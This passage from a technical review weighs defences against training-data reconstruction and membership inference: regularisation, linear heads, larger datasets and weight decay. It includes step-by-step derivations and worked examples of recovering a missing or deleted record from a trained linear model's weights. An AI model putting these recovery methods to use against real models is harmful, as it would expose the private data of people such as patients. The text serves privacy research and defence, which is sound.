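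The effect of the number of parameters also depends on regularisation, which is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, confirmed that making a classifier wider, and changing nothing else, usually makes it both more accurate and easier to attack. They then varied the amount of regularisation at each width. For neural networks they used early stopping, which ends training before the model has fully fitted its data. With the right amount of regularisation, a wider network could be harder to attack than an equally accurate narrow one. They proved a similar result for logistic regression with weight decay.

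Weight decay had the opposite effect in the linear regression studied in *Parameters or Privacy*, where a stronger penalty made membership inference easier. The two results concern different losses and different assumptions about the data, so neither gives a general rule about penalties. Together, though, they weaken the case for shrinking a model as the first response to a privacy problem. Larger models may also work better for private training, since some studies of fine-tuning found that they were more accurate at the same level of differential privacy.

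None of this work measured reconstruction, but early stopping could in principle also protect a wide head against it. Oz and colleagues tracked a DINO head during training and could reconstruct few training images from it in the first 1,000 steps. Its accuracy rose by only a little more than 1.5 percentage points between about 2,000 and 10,000 steps. Stopping before images became recoverable would therefore have lowered its accuracy by perhaps two percentage points. Early stopping would help less against an attacker who has the starting weights, because the attack of Loo and colleagues does not require training to have converged.

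## Training only a linear head

A linear head is the smallest possible head, with no hidden units. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and predicts a class from the sign of the total. For embeddings of 768 numbers this takes 769 parameters, compared with 38,501 for the narrowest head that Oz and colleagues attacked. They reported that their attack works poorly on linear heads but gave no figures, so the support for this defence is mostly theoretical.

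### A single weighted sum

Write the head's output on an embedding $x$ as $w^\top x + b$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$ itself, and its gradient with respect to $b$ is 1, so the stationarity equation becomes

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i, \qquad b = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i .$$

A linear head with one output gives the attacker $d+1$ equations for $n(d+1)$ unknowns, or $1/n$ equations per unknown. For 100 pictures the ratio is 0.01. The 50-unit head, which still leaked six pictures out of 100, had a ratio of 0.5. A head for $C$ classes has $d+1$ weights per class, which raises the ratio to $C/n$.

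A small case shows how little the weights determine. Let each embedding have two numbers, leave out the bias, and train on $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,1)$ with label $-1$. The smallest weights that give both examples a score of at least 1 are $w = (1,-1)$, and indeed

$$\tfrac12\,(2,1) - \tfrac32\,(0,1) = (1,-1).$$

The examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ produce the same weights, with both coefficients equal to 1. So does any pair $(1+t,\,t)$ and $(s,\,1+s)$ with $s$ and $t$ at least zero. A single positive example, $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, also produces them, so the attacker cannot tell whether there were two training examples or one. Higher dimensions leave more unknowns free. Two embeddings of 768 numbers and their coefficients make 1,538 unknowns. The stationarity equation and the two margin conditions give at most 771 equations, which leaves at least 767 unknowns free.

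Standardizing the embeddings, a common preparation step, can undo this protection when there are very few examples. Oz and colleagues subtracted the mean training embedding from every embedding and divided by the standard deviation, coordinate by coordinate. They regard the means and standard deviations as part of the model, since new pictures need the same treatment, so anyone who receives the model also receives 1,536 statistics of the training set. With only two examples, of opposite labels, these statistics give the two values in each coordinate but not which example has which. The attacker can work that out from the weights and recover both embeddings, because after standardizing, the second embedding is exactly the negative of the first, and $w$ is a multiple of the first. With more examples, the statistics only raise the ratio to about $3/n$, but a developer with a tiny training set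 would do better to compute them from public pictures.

Heads with many classes and few examples per class are also vulnerable. In the multi-class version of the attack, the weights for a class are a weighted sum of its margin examples, minus a weighted sum of examples from other classes for which it was the closest wrong answer. If a face-recognition head is trained on one photograph per person, $C/n$ is 1, and the weights for a person whom few others resemble point almost exactly in the direction of their photograph's embedding. An attacker could try to reconstruct the photograph from that direction without first having to separate it from other examples.

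### Whether a better search would help

A stronger attack could succeed against a linear head if the current one fails because its search is poor, but not if the weights lack the information needed to recover the training data. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, complains that researchers usually assume the search is at fault. He gives the example of fitting a straight line to the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ give the same line, $f(x)=x$, so no attack can recover the original points from the line alone.

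In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that is all the model depends on, so datasets with the same summary can't be told apart by examining the model. Wynne proved a version of this for trained models. Attacks of this family look for weighted candidate examples that satisfy the same gradient condition as the training set, and he showed that such candidates match the training set only in the total, over all examples, of the loss gradient at the trained weights. For a linear head, each example's gradient is its embedding, with a 1 appended for the bias, multiplied by a number that depends on how well the head predicts that example. The total is therefore a list of $d+1$ numbers. In a head with hidden units, the gradient also depends on which units the example activates, so the total contains many different sums.

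Releasing more than one set of weights for a linear model does not necessarily expose individuals either. Wynne considered a Bayesian linear regression, fitted to 434 records, that predicts children's test scores from their mothers' IQ. Fitting such a model produces a large sample of plausible weights instead of one best setting. He showed that an attacker who matches the sample perfectly learns the number of records, the sums of the scores, and the sums of their squares and products, none of which is an individual record.

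If an attacker has only the weights and no other information, a better search cannot remove the protection of a linear head, because that protection is a property of the model. But Wynne assumes that the attacker knows nothing about where the data came from, and real attackers know a good deal about it. A blend of two embeddings may fit the equation as well as the true embeddings do, even if no natural photograph has that blend as its embedding. An attacker who searched directly for plausible photographs could discard such solutions.

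The attacker's task is even easier with a set of candidate pictures to choose from. Specifying which 100 pictures from a collection of a million were in the training set takes about 1,500 bits, and a linear head with 769 32-bit weights can hold over 24,000. The head's small size therefore doesn't rule out identifying the training pictures, though the search may not be feasible.

The evidence from membership inference is mixed. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran leading membership attacks on linear models trained on tables of personal data, such as census data used to predict income, and the attacks did little better than guessing. Such models are usually trained on far more records than they have features. A head trained on 100 embeddings of 768 numbers each has far more parameters than examples, and Tan and colleagues proved that linear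 regression becomes easier to attack under that condition. The results on tabular data are therefore weak evidence that a head trained on a few dozen medical images would resist these attacks.

### When the attacker knows every other example

The mixing that protects a linear head disappears when an attacker already knows $n-1$ of the $n$ training examples. Balle and colleagues proved that this informed attacker can recover the missing record exactly from a generalised linear model. These models include linear regression, ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) and logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear head.

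To see why, give every record an extra first feature equal to 1, so that the first weight acts as the bias. The model predicts $h(x^\top\theta)$, where $h$ leaves its input unchanged in linear regression and is the S-shaped sigmoid function in logistic regression, with labels 0 and 1. Let $r_i = h(x_i^\top\theta) - y_i$ be the model's error on record $i$, and let $\rho$ be the strength of the weight decay, which is zero if there is none. If training reaches the minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero:

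$$\sum_i r_i x_i + \rho\,\theta = 0 .$$

Now move the term for the missing record $(x,y)$, with error $r$, to one side:

$$r\,x = -\Big(\sum_{\text{known } i} r_i x_i + \rho\,\theta\Big) = v .$$

The attacker can compute $v$, since it involves only the known records and the trained weights. The first feature of $x$ is 1, so the first entry of $v$, written $v_1$, must be $r$. Hence

$$x = \frac{v}{v_1}, \qquad y = h(x^\top\theta) - v_1 .$$

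For example, fitting a line by least squares to $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,5)$ gives the prediction $-0.5 + 2.5u$ for an input $u$. An attacker who knows the first two points computes their errors, prediction minus label, as $-0.5$ and $1$. The errors sum to $0.5$, and the errors multiplied by the inputs sum to $1$, so $v = (-0.5,\,-1)$. Dividing $v$ by its first entry gives $(1,2)$, so the missing input is 2. The line predicts 4.5 there, and subtracting the error at that point, $-0.5$, gives the missing label, 5.

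The attacker doesn't need to guess what the missing record looks like, and Balle and colleagues note that the attack works whether or not the model overfits. However, the model must have a bias term. For linear regression without one, they give another formula, which requires the attacker to know the missing record's label and returns two candidates. For a head on a backbone, the attacker recovers an embedding and must still turn it into a picture. This embedding has the correct length, which the weights-only attack often gets badly wrong.

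The formula also assumes that training reached a unique minimum. If training stops early, the leftover gradient distorts $v$, which matters most for records on which the model's error is small. Without weight decay, logistic regression may have no minimum, because larger weights always lower the loss when a linear head can separate the classes perfectly. A head on 768 features can do this for almost any set of up to 769 examples. The formula does not apply as it stands in such cases, but adding weight decay guarantees that a minimum exists.

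A linear head can protect training data less well than a nonlinear one against an informed attacker. Balle and colleagues attacked neural networks by training many copies of the model, each with a different stand-in for the missing example, and then training a second network to turn a model's weights into a picture. On handwritten digits, the average squared error was 0.0089 when the attacker knew the model's random starting weights and 0.0695 when the attacker did not. The second figure is well above 0.0232, the error from choosing the most similar picture the attacker already has. Random starting weights give no such protection to a linear head with a unique minimum, because training reaches the same final weights from any start.

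Having few parameters did not stop this attack either. When Balle and colleagues shrank the digit classifier's hidden layer to a single unit, leaving 805 parameters, the average error was 0.0079, about the same as with 100 units.

### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

Few attackers know every training record but one, but far more could save two successive versions of a published model. If the versions differ only because the developer deleted one person's data at their request, having both is often enough to reconstruct that data. Bertran and colleagues studied this situation, which arises in machine unlearning, the removal of a person's influence from a trained model. Their attacker has the weights from before and after the deletion and some public data from the same distribution, but none of the training records.

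The derivation for ridge regression takes two lines. Let the matrix $X$ and the vector $Y$ hold the training features and labels, and let $M = X^\top X + \rho I$. The weights before the deletion, $\theta^+$, and after it, $\theta^-$, satisfy

$$M\theta^+ = X^\top Y, \qquad (M - xx^\top)\,\theta^- = X^\top Y - yx ,$$

where $(x,y)$ is the deleted record. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

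$$M(\theta^+ - \theta^-) = (y - x^\top\theta^-)\,x .$$

The right side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single number. The attacker does not know $M$ but can estimate it from public data, because $X^\top X$ reflects how the features vary together in the population. The attacker also knows that the bias feature equals 1, so dividing by that entry removes any error in the overall scale.

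Deleting $(2,5)$ from the earlier example changes the weights from $(-0.5,\,2.5)$ to $(0,1)$. Multiplying the difference by $M$, which here has rows $(3,3)$ and $(3,5)$, gives $(3,6)$. Dividing by the first entry gives $(1,2)$, so the deleted input was 2.

For other losses there is no exact formula, so Bertran and colleagues approximate the effect of retraining with one step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss. The attacker again estimates that curvature from public data. With several classes, the attacker can also recover the deleted record's label, because the gradient of its loss with respect to the biases is negative for the correct class and positive for all the others.

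They tested the attack on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, using half of each dataset for training and half as public data. Some models were linear in the pixels, and others in 4,096 random Fourier features, a fixed nonlinear transformation of the picture. The reconstructions resembled the deleted pictures more closely than two baselines did: the average public picture and the public picture whose prediction changed most after the deletion. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10. In these tests, the developer retrained the model from scratch after every deletion, so incomplete unlearning did not cause the leak.

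A developer can make the attack harder by handling deletions in batches. If $k$ people leave at once, the same subtraction gives a weighted sum of their $k$ records, which the attacker must again separate. The attack should also weaken when the training set is small relative to the number of features. For example, with 100 embeddings of 768 numbers, $X^\top X$ has rank at most 100, and an attacker would estimate it poorly from public data. Neither batching nor a small training set guarantees protection, and Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy for models that developers update in response to deletions.

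### Linear heads on long feature vectors

The random-features model of the previous section is also linear in its trained weights, yet it leaks its whole training set once it has more than about $dn$ features. Iurada and colleagues saw the same threshold when they trained such a model with the logistic loss on 100 synthetic examples of 100 numbers each. Linearity alone therefore does not protect a linear head. Protection also depends on the length of the feature vector and on a nonlinear map from inputs to features, which rules out blends of the training examples.

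A backbone is a nonlinear map from pictures to features, so a linear head on top of it belongs to the same family. Its main protection is the short embedding. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and its embedding has 768, which gives about 0.005 equations per pixel value even for a training set of one picture. Developers sometimes use longer feature vectors. The ViT backbone divides a picture into 196 patches and produces 768 numbers for each patch and another 768 for the whole picture. A linear head on all of these would have about 151,000 weights, or about one per pixel value. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a long feature vector could cause leaks well before the head reaches $dn$ parameters. A developer who chooses a linear head for privacy should keep the feature vector short.

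### The heads of language models

Language models also end in a linear layer, but it is much larger. It turns an internal vector into one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, so $C$ is in the tens of thousands. Each position in the training text counts as one example. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, fine-tuned on a text of 100,000 tokens, has a ratio $C/n$ of 0.5, the same as the 50-unit image head that leaked.

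An early comparison suggests that training only the head is a poor defence for language models. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) compared ways of fine-tuning these models and found that those with only the head trained were the most vulnerable to membership inference and to the extraction of training text. Models fine-tuned by training small inserted modules called adapters were less vulnerable to extraction. Language models have grown a great deal since then, and these attacks differ from the one based on the stationarity equation, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that advice about two-class image heads applies to text.

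### The data behind the backbone

Training only a linear head protects, at best, the examples used to train the head. Freezing the backbone preserves whatever it has memorised from its own training data. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can only query the finished classifier can tell which pictures were in the backbone's training set. This attack, called membership inference, does not recover the pictures.

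The attacker trains 128 imitation backbones, some with the target picture and some without, and fits a new final layer to each. A separate classifier then learns how the picture's presence changes the outputs, even though the new task may have no class for it. In one example, a photograph of a dugong in the backbone's training data changed how confidently the final classifier predicted "elephant" or "platypus".

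Training only the final layer exposed the backbone's training data the most. The table shows the share of training pictures that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures. One backbone was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then adapted to CIFAR-10. The other was trained on Tiny ImageNet and then adapted to Caltech 101, a set of photographs of about 100 kinds of object.

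| Layers trained for the new task | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet to Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| Last two | 5.6% | 26.5% |
| Last three | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Updating more layers overwrites some of what the backbone learned, but it also lets more parameters retain information about the new training data. A developer who starts from a public backbone only has to protect the new data. But a hospital that trains its own backbone on patients' scans, and then gives partners linear classifiers built on it, has to protect both the scans and the data used to train the classifiers.

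### Freezing layers against model inversion

Ho, Koh and colleagues, in *Model Inversion Robustness*, proposed a milder form of the same defence. They train a model on public data, freeze its first few layers, and fine-tune the rest on the private data. They tested the defence against model inversion, mostly on face recognition. An attack succeeds in these tests if the generated face passes for the right person, even if it doesn't copy a training photograph.

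| Model and private data | Parameters trained on private data | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, celebrity faces | 16.8 of 16.8 million | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| | 13.9 of 16.8 million | 83.4% | 51.7% |
| IR152, celebrity faces | 62.6 of 62.6 million | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| | 17.8 of 62.6 million | 86.7% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18, faces of actors | 11.7 of 11.7 million | 94.2% | 88.5% |
| | 8.9 of 11.7 million | 91.1% | 22.4% |
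| ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | All | 75.1% | 91.9% |
| | 27.9 million | 79.5% | 60.9% |

The attacks differ between models, so only the paired rows are comparable. A less accurate model is generally harder to invert, which could explain part of the improvement. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models of equal accuracy. For VGG16 at about 83% accuracy, freezing the early layers still cut the attack's success by a third. Ho and colleagues suggest that the early layers matter a good deal for inversion but less for the particular classification task, and support this by measuring how strongly each task depends on each layer.

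These results favour freezing, but they do not show that freezing everything except a linear head would be safer still. A linear head makes it trivial to find the embedding that scores highest for a class, which is one step of model inversion. Among embeddings of a fixed length, it is the one that points in the direction of the class's weights, so the attacker only has to turn that direction into a picture. As with other model inversion, the picture is most revealing when the class is a single person.

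### How much accuracy a linear head gives up

A linear head is unlikely to have trouble fitting a small training set, because 768 features are enough to separate almost any 100 labelled examples. Hidden units could still improve predictions on new pictures if the boundary between the classes is curved in the space of embeddings. A curved boundary might help on the two-class tasks of Oz and colleagues, which each grouped several unrelated dishes or species into one class. The size of any gain on those tasks is unknown, because no accuracy is available for a linear head.

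*Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared training only a linear head with fine-tuning the whole model on ten benchmarks. On average, fine-tuning the whole model was 2 percentage points more accurate on new data like the training data, but 7 points less accurate on data that differed from it, such as pictures from another source or in another style. The paper suggests that fine-tuning changes the backbone's features to suit the training examples and leaves them less useful for other data. A developer who expects conditions to change, as when a classifier moves from one hospital to another, may therefore lose no accuracy by training only the head.

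Training only a linear head requires a backbone whose features suit the task. Abascal and colleagues had to train every layer when they adapted a CIFAR-100 backbone to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The breeds resembled none of the classes the backbone had learned, so a classifier with frozen layers would have had little or no use. Ho and colleagues found a similar limit with VGG16. Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 percentage points when they trained 13.9 million of its parameters on the private faces, and with only 9.1 million it fell so far that they considered the model unusable. Their backbone had been trained on general photographs, so it was unlikely to represent the details needed to tell celebrities apart.

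The loss of accuracy is therefore likely to be smallest for broad categories and a large modern backbone, and largest for fine distinctions in a specialised field. For medical images, it could be small or large, depending on the backbone's training data. A developer can measure the loss by comparing a linear head with a head that has hidden units, since both train quickly and can use the same stored embeddings.

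## Using a larger training set

Adding training data gives the attacker more unknowns but no more equations if the model stays the same size. It may also leave a smaller share of the examples on the margin, and only those examples appear in the stationarity equation. Both effects should lower the average risk to people in the training set. The number of people whose data an attacker can recover may still rise, because the set contains more people.

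### The share recovered and the number recovered

The table shows how many training embeddings Oz and colleagues recovered from their three widest heads as the training set grew to 2,000 food pictures, with the share of the training set in brackets.

| Training pictures | 500 hidden units | 1,000 hidden units | 2,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| 50 | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 49 (98%) |
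| 100 | 73 (73%) | 80 (80%) | 90 (90%) |
| 300 | 31 (10%) | 49 (16%) | 108 (36%) |
| 500 | 13 (3%) | 43 (9%) | 79 (16%) |
| 1,000 | 7 (0.7%) | 0 (0%) | 40 (4%) |
| 2,000 | 3 (0.2%) | 12 (0.6%) | 23 (1%) |

The share of training pictures recovered almost always falls as the training set grows, but the number recovered can rise at first. With 2,000 hidden units, going from 100 pictures to 300 cut the share from 90% to 36% but raised the number from 90 to 108. At 2,000 pictures, the attack still recovered 23. Each result appears to come from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. With the 1,000-unit head, the attack recovered none of 1,000 pictures but 12 of 2,000, which is hard to explain except by chance or the search settings.

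Someone whose picture is already in the training set cares about the chance that an attacker recovers it, and the share recovered is the average of that chance across all the pictures. If the 108 recoveries fell evenly across the 300 pictures, the attack would recover 36 of the original 100 pictures instead of 90, along with 72 of the 200 new ones. The original contributors would be much safer, but the newcomers' risk would rise from zero to 36%. The number recovered therefore matters to anyone deciding whether to contribute, and to a developer or regulator who has to count the people harmed.

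A share of 1% can mean a 1% risk for everyone or near-certain recovery for a few people. Membership inference researchers usually judge a model by the members an attacker can identify with confidence. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that this fits EU data protection law, under which it matters whether someone is reasonably likely to be able to single a person out. A low average risk does not rule that out.

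### Accidental matches

A larger training set contains more pictures that a reconstruction might resemble by chance, which makes a count of successful reconstructions harder to interpret. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) considers an attack that ignores the model and always outputs the same picture. If a fraction $\kappa$ of all pictures would count as matching that picture, the chance that at least one of $n$ training pictures matches is $1-(1-\kappa)^n$. For $\kappa = 1\%$, this is about 10% with 10 training pictures, 33% with 40 and over 99% with 500.

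They therefore also measure how often a reconstruction matches an example in an equally large set that the model was not trained on, and tighten the definition of a match until this false-positive rate is 1%. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the training procedure, the size of the training set and the kind of data it came from, but none of the examples. As in Balle and colleagues' attack on neural networks, the attacker trains a second network to turn a classifier's weights into an image.

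When the training set grew from 10 pictures to 40, the chance that the reconstruction matched a training picture fell from 43% to 5% for handwritten digits, from 22% to 5% for CIFAR-10 and from 39% to 4% for celebrity faces. With a fixed definition of a match, the chance for digits would have fallen only from 64% to 37%, because the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 10%. The digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers had linear heads, with one picture per class in the smaller sets and four in the larger. A linear head therefore did not prevent reconstruction when each class had a single example, and a few more examples per class made reconstruction much less likely.

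Accidental matches probably explain few of the recoveries that Oz and colleagues counted. The attack recovered no pictures from a head with 50 hidden units and one from a head with 100, although both heads were trained on 2,000 pictures, which gave the attack just as many to match by accident.

### How many examples lie on the margin

Retraining a linear classifier to the maximum margin without an example that was off the margin would give the same classifier, which would still classify that example correctly. Deleting examples one at a time can therefore cause mistakes only on margin examples, and *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) cites bounds on a classifier's error on new data that use this argument. A classifier with a small share of its examples on the margin is thus likely to be accurate as well as harder to attack. Real training stops before reaching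 the maximum margin, so every example has at least a small effect on the classifier.

Buzaglo and colleagues suspect that the number of margin examples changes little as a training set grows within the same classes. They noticed that networks trained on 500 pictures yielded about as many good reconstructions as networks trained on 50 pictures per class, even when those had far fewer pictures in total. If the number of margin examples stays constant, their share of the training set falls in proportion to $1/n$, while the number open to attack stays the same. Any drop in the number recovered would then have to come from the search or from the shortage of equations.

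The share of training examples on the margin may not fall at first either, because in high dimensions every example can lie on the margin. For a linear classifier whose input features vary equally and independently in all directions, this happens with high probability when the dimension is roughly $n \log n$ or more, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For embeddings of 768 numbers, that means training sets of up to about 150 examples. This figure is only a rough guide, because real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others and a head with hidden units is not linear. But it suggests that a developer who goes from 30 examples to 100 may still have every example on the margin.

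### Adding examples and adding classes

Buzaglo and colleagues also varied network width and training-set size together, using classifiers trained directly on CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. The networks had two hidden layers of 5 to 1,000 units each, and the training sets held 10 to 500 pictures. With 10 pictures, the attack recovered the whole training set from networks with more than 10 units per layer (more than 50 for networks trained on squared error). With 500 pictures, it recovered at most 8%, or 40 pictures, so the larger set again exposed more pictures in total.

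The largest test by Buzaglo and colleagues used 5,000 pictures, 50 from each of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset, and a network with hidden layers of 10,000 units. The attack recovered a few dozen pictures, or roughly 1%. The two proposed reasons, too few equations and too few examples on the margin, don't explain this low share well. The network has about 132 million weights for 15 million unknowns, or more than eight equations per unknown, and most of the training examples were on or near the margin. Buzaglo and colleagues take this as a sign that a better attack might recover many more pictures.

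Shen and colleagues also found signs that the search was working poorly. When they attacked a ten-class network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the error being minimised kept rising and falling, probably because examples repeatedly crossed the boundaries between classes. Splitting stalled candidates occasionally improved individual pictures greatly but gave inconsistent results, and they turned to a set of 100 pictures to study the method more cleanly. Protection that depends on the search being difficult is unreliable, since it could disappear as search methods improve.

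The effect of a larger training set also depends on whether the added data brings new classes. Of 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures, Buzaglo and colleagues recovered 101 from a ten-class network and 40 from a two-class one. In another series of networks, also trained on 500 pictures each, they recovered more than six times as many with ten classes as with two. When they added classes and kept the number of pictures per class fixed, recovery became easier with each increase, even though the training set was growing. They attribute this to a classifier with more classes having more boundaries, and so more examples close to one.

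A hospital that doubles its training set with more scans of the same two diagnoses should therefore lower the risk to each patient, but the risk could rise if it doubles the set by adding ten new diagnoses. These experiments used difficult tasks and weak classifiers (the ten-class network was only 32% accurate), so the effect may be smaller for a good backbone that already separates the classes.

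### Who stays exposed

Extra data does not protect all training examples equally. For heads on pretrained backbones, Oz and colleagues found a strong correlation between how close an example lay to the decision boundary and how well their attack recovered it. Similarly, Buzaglo and colleagues found that in networks trained to predict a number instead of a class, the examples with the largest errors were the easiest to reconstruct.

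These hard examples are often unusual pictures. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the CIFAR-10 pictures whose membership was easiest to detect were mostly at the edges of their classes. They included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large blue sky. Adding thousands of ordinary cat pictures to the training set does not make the cat behind the net less unusual, though adding pictures of other partly hidden cats might.

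Members of small groups have the same problem. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how much one example changes a model's predictions. For a whole training set of $n$ examples, the change shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but for a member of a group of size $n_g$, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n_g$, because the model's behaviour on people in that group depends mostly on the group's other members. By this estimate, a patient who is one of 20 with a rare condition is about as exposed in a training set of 20,000 as in one of 200. The analysis concerns membership inference, but reconstruction attacks also rely on the change that one example causes in a model.

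*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for privacy methods that specifically protect margin examples. Deleting these examples would not be enough, because a classifier retrained on the remaining data has its own margin examples.

### What membership inference suggests about how much data is enough

No reconstruction experiment has covered enough training-set sizes for a developer to work out how much data to collect. The closest substitute is *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024), which measures how membership inference weakens as the number of examples per class, $S$, grows.

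Their theory uses a simple classifier that scores an embedding $x$ by its inner product with the average of the $S$ training embeddings in a class. Let $m$ be the true mean of the class and $\Sigma$ the covariance of embeddings within it. If $x$ is in the training set, it pulls the average towards itself by $(x-m)/S$, which changes its own score by $x^\top(x-m)/S$. The random choice of the other examples makes the score vary by about $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x/S}$. The attacker has to detect the first quantity against the second, and their ratio is

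$$\frac{x^\top(x-m)}{\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}} .$$

The attacker's advantage, meaning the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$ once $S$ is large. Quadrupling the number of examples per class then halves the advantage. The ratio also tends to be larger for examples far from the class mean, which fits the evidence on outliers.

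In experiments with linear heads on a ViT backbone, the attacker's advantage fell at roughly this rate on average. For the most exposed example in Patch Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tissue images, it fell much more slowly, and halving it would take about 13 times as much data. Having more classes made both reconstruction and membership inference easier, though the effect on membership inference was less consistent.

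Tobaben and colleagues then extrapolated how much data would limit the attack to the success rate that differential privacy permits at a given privacy budget. At a budget of 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members may correctly flag at most about 27% of members. A two-class head would meet that limit on average with 160 examples per class, but would need about 7 million to meet it for the most exposed example. If the attacker wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members, meeting the limit takes 19,000 examples per class even on average. They add that with that much data and a good backbone, training with differential privacy often causes almost no loss of accuracy, so a developer who could rely on data volume could usually have the formal guarantee instead.

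These figures may be too high even for membership inference. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that drawing the imitation models' training data from one fixed pool inflates estimates of vulnerability. Tobaben and colleagues used this kind of method.

The figures are probably much too high for reconstruction, which is harder. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves that membership inference leads to reconstruction when the attacker designs the data distribution, so that every training example comes from a list the attacker already has. The attacker tests each candidate on the list, but even then the test has to be extremely accurate. In the paper's construction, 100 training examples might come from a list of 100,000, and the false-positive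 rate would have to be around one in a million. At a rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about 100 candidates, as many as the whole training set. There is usually no such list for photographs, and *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) calls it unreasonable to test every possible image.

The trend is more likely to carry over to reconstruction than the exact numbers. Both kinds of attack depend on how far one example moves the weights, so reconstruction should also become less successful with more examples per class, though more slowly for unusual examples. Tobaben and colleagues warn that their law covers fine-tuned models and may not hold for networks trained from scratch, or against an attacker who knows other members of the training set.

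### Attackers who know more

A larger training set makes almost no difference to the informed attacker, who already knows all the added examples. When Balle and colleagues increased the training set of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 5,000 pictures to 50,000, the average squared error of their reconstructions fell from 0.0049 to 0.0039. Choosing the most similar picture the attacker already had gave an error of 0.0291. On handwritten digits, the reconstruction error was 0.0094 with 1,000 training pictures and 0.0089 with 10,000.

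Extra data is more effective against the shortcut of Tansley and colleagues, which searches only the directions in which the training data vary. If the training set has $n$ embeddings and $n$ is below 768, the attacker has about $n^2$ numbers to find, so tripling the set from 100 embeddings to 300 gives the attacker nine times as many numbers to find. The benefit is smaller if the data vary in only a few dozen directions, however many examples there are.

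### The cost, and fields with little data

Unlike the other three defences, a larger training set usually makes a classifier more accurate. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Balle and colleagues reached about 40% accuracy with 5,000 training pictures and about 50% with 50,000. But the extra data has to be collected and labelled, and labels are expensive when only a specialist can supply them. The extra computing is small for a head on a frozen backbone, which processes each picture only once, but much larger for a network trained from scratch.

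A larger training set also exposes more people. Each person added becomes a possible target for current attacks and for better ones developed after the weights are published. Developers with more data also tend to train larger models, which can cancel the benefit. When Oz and colleagues went from 100 pictures and 500 hidden units to 300 pictures and 2,000 units, the number of recoveries rose from 73 to 108.

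Larger training sets are hardest to obtain in medicine, where their protection is most needed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that models trained on small groups of patients often memorise heavily. The total number of records can also overstate the size of the training set. Maciazek and Allison note that developers often correct an imbalance between classes by discarding examples from the larger class, which can leave a few dozen examples in all. For example, a hospital with 10,000 scans, including 30 cases of a disease, may end up training on 60 scans.

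Augmentation, training on flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of each picture, is a poor substitute for new data. It multiplies the training inputs but adds no new people, and a leaked copy reveals the original. An attacker who knows the usual transformations can treat all the copies as versions of one unknown picture, so the number of unknown pixel values need not grow. Each picture also has several copies that could lie on the margin. The copies might still make the search harder, but Buzaglo and colleagues trained without augmentation, so its effect on their attack remains untested.

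Adding public images looks more promising, because nobody is harmed when an attacker recovers one. Suppose a clinic adds 1,900 public images to 100 private ones and trains a head with 2,000 hidden units. If the attack recovered 23 images, as it did from 2,000 food images, and they were spread evenly across the set, only about one would be private. The private images might be much more exposed if they came from a different scanner or a different group of patients, because they would then be the outliers. The clinic would therefore have to choose public images that closely resemble its own.

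Synthetic pictures could serve the same purpose if their generator was trained only on public data. Researchers have extracted training images from image generators, so a generator trained on the clinic's own patients could produce near copies of real scans, and reconstructing those copies would expose the patients' data.

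## Training without weight decay

Weight decay penalises the squared size of a model's weights. Developers use it to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training examples and then predicts poorly on new data. Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay can make those examples easier to reconstruct, even though one might expect it to protect them.

Overfitting concerns a model's predictions on new data, while reconstruction depends on what an attacker can work out from the weights. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each training step, so a weight keeps its value only if the training examples keep pushing it the other way. Once the two forces balance, the weights consist entirely of contributions from the training examples, with nothing else left in them to hinder an attacker.

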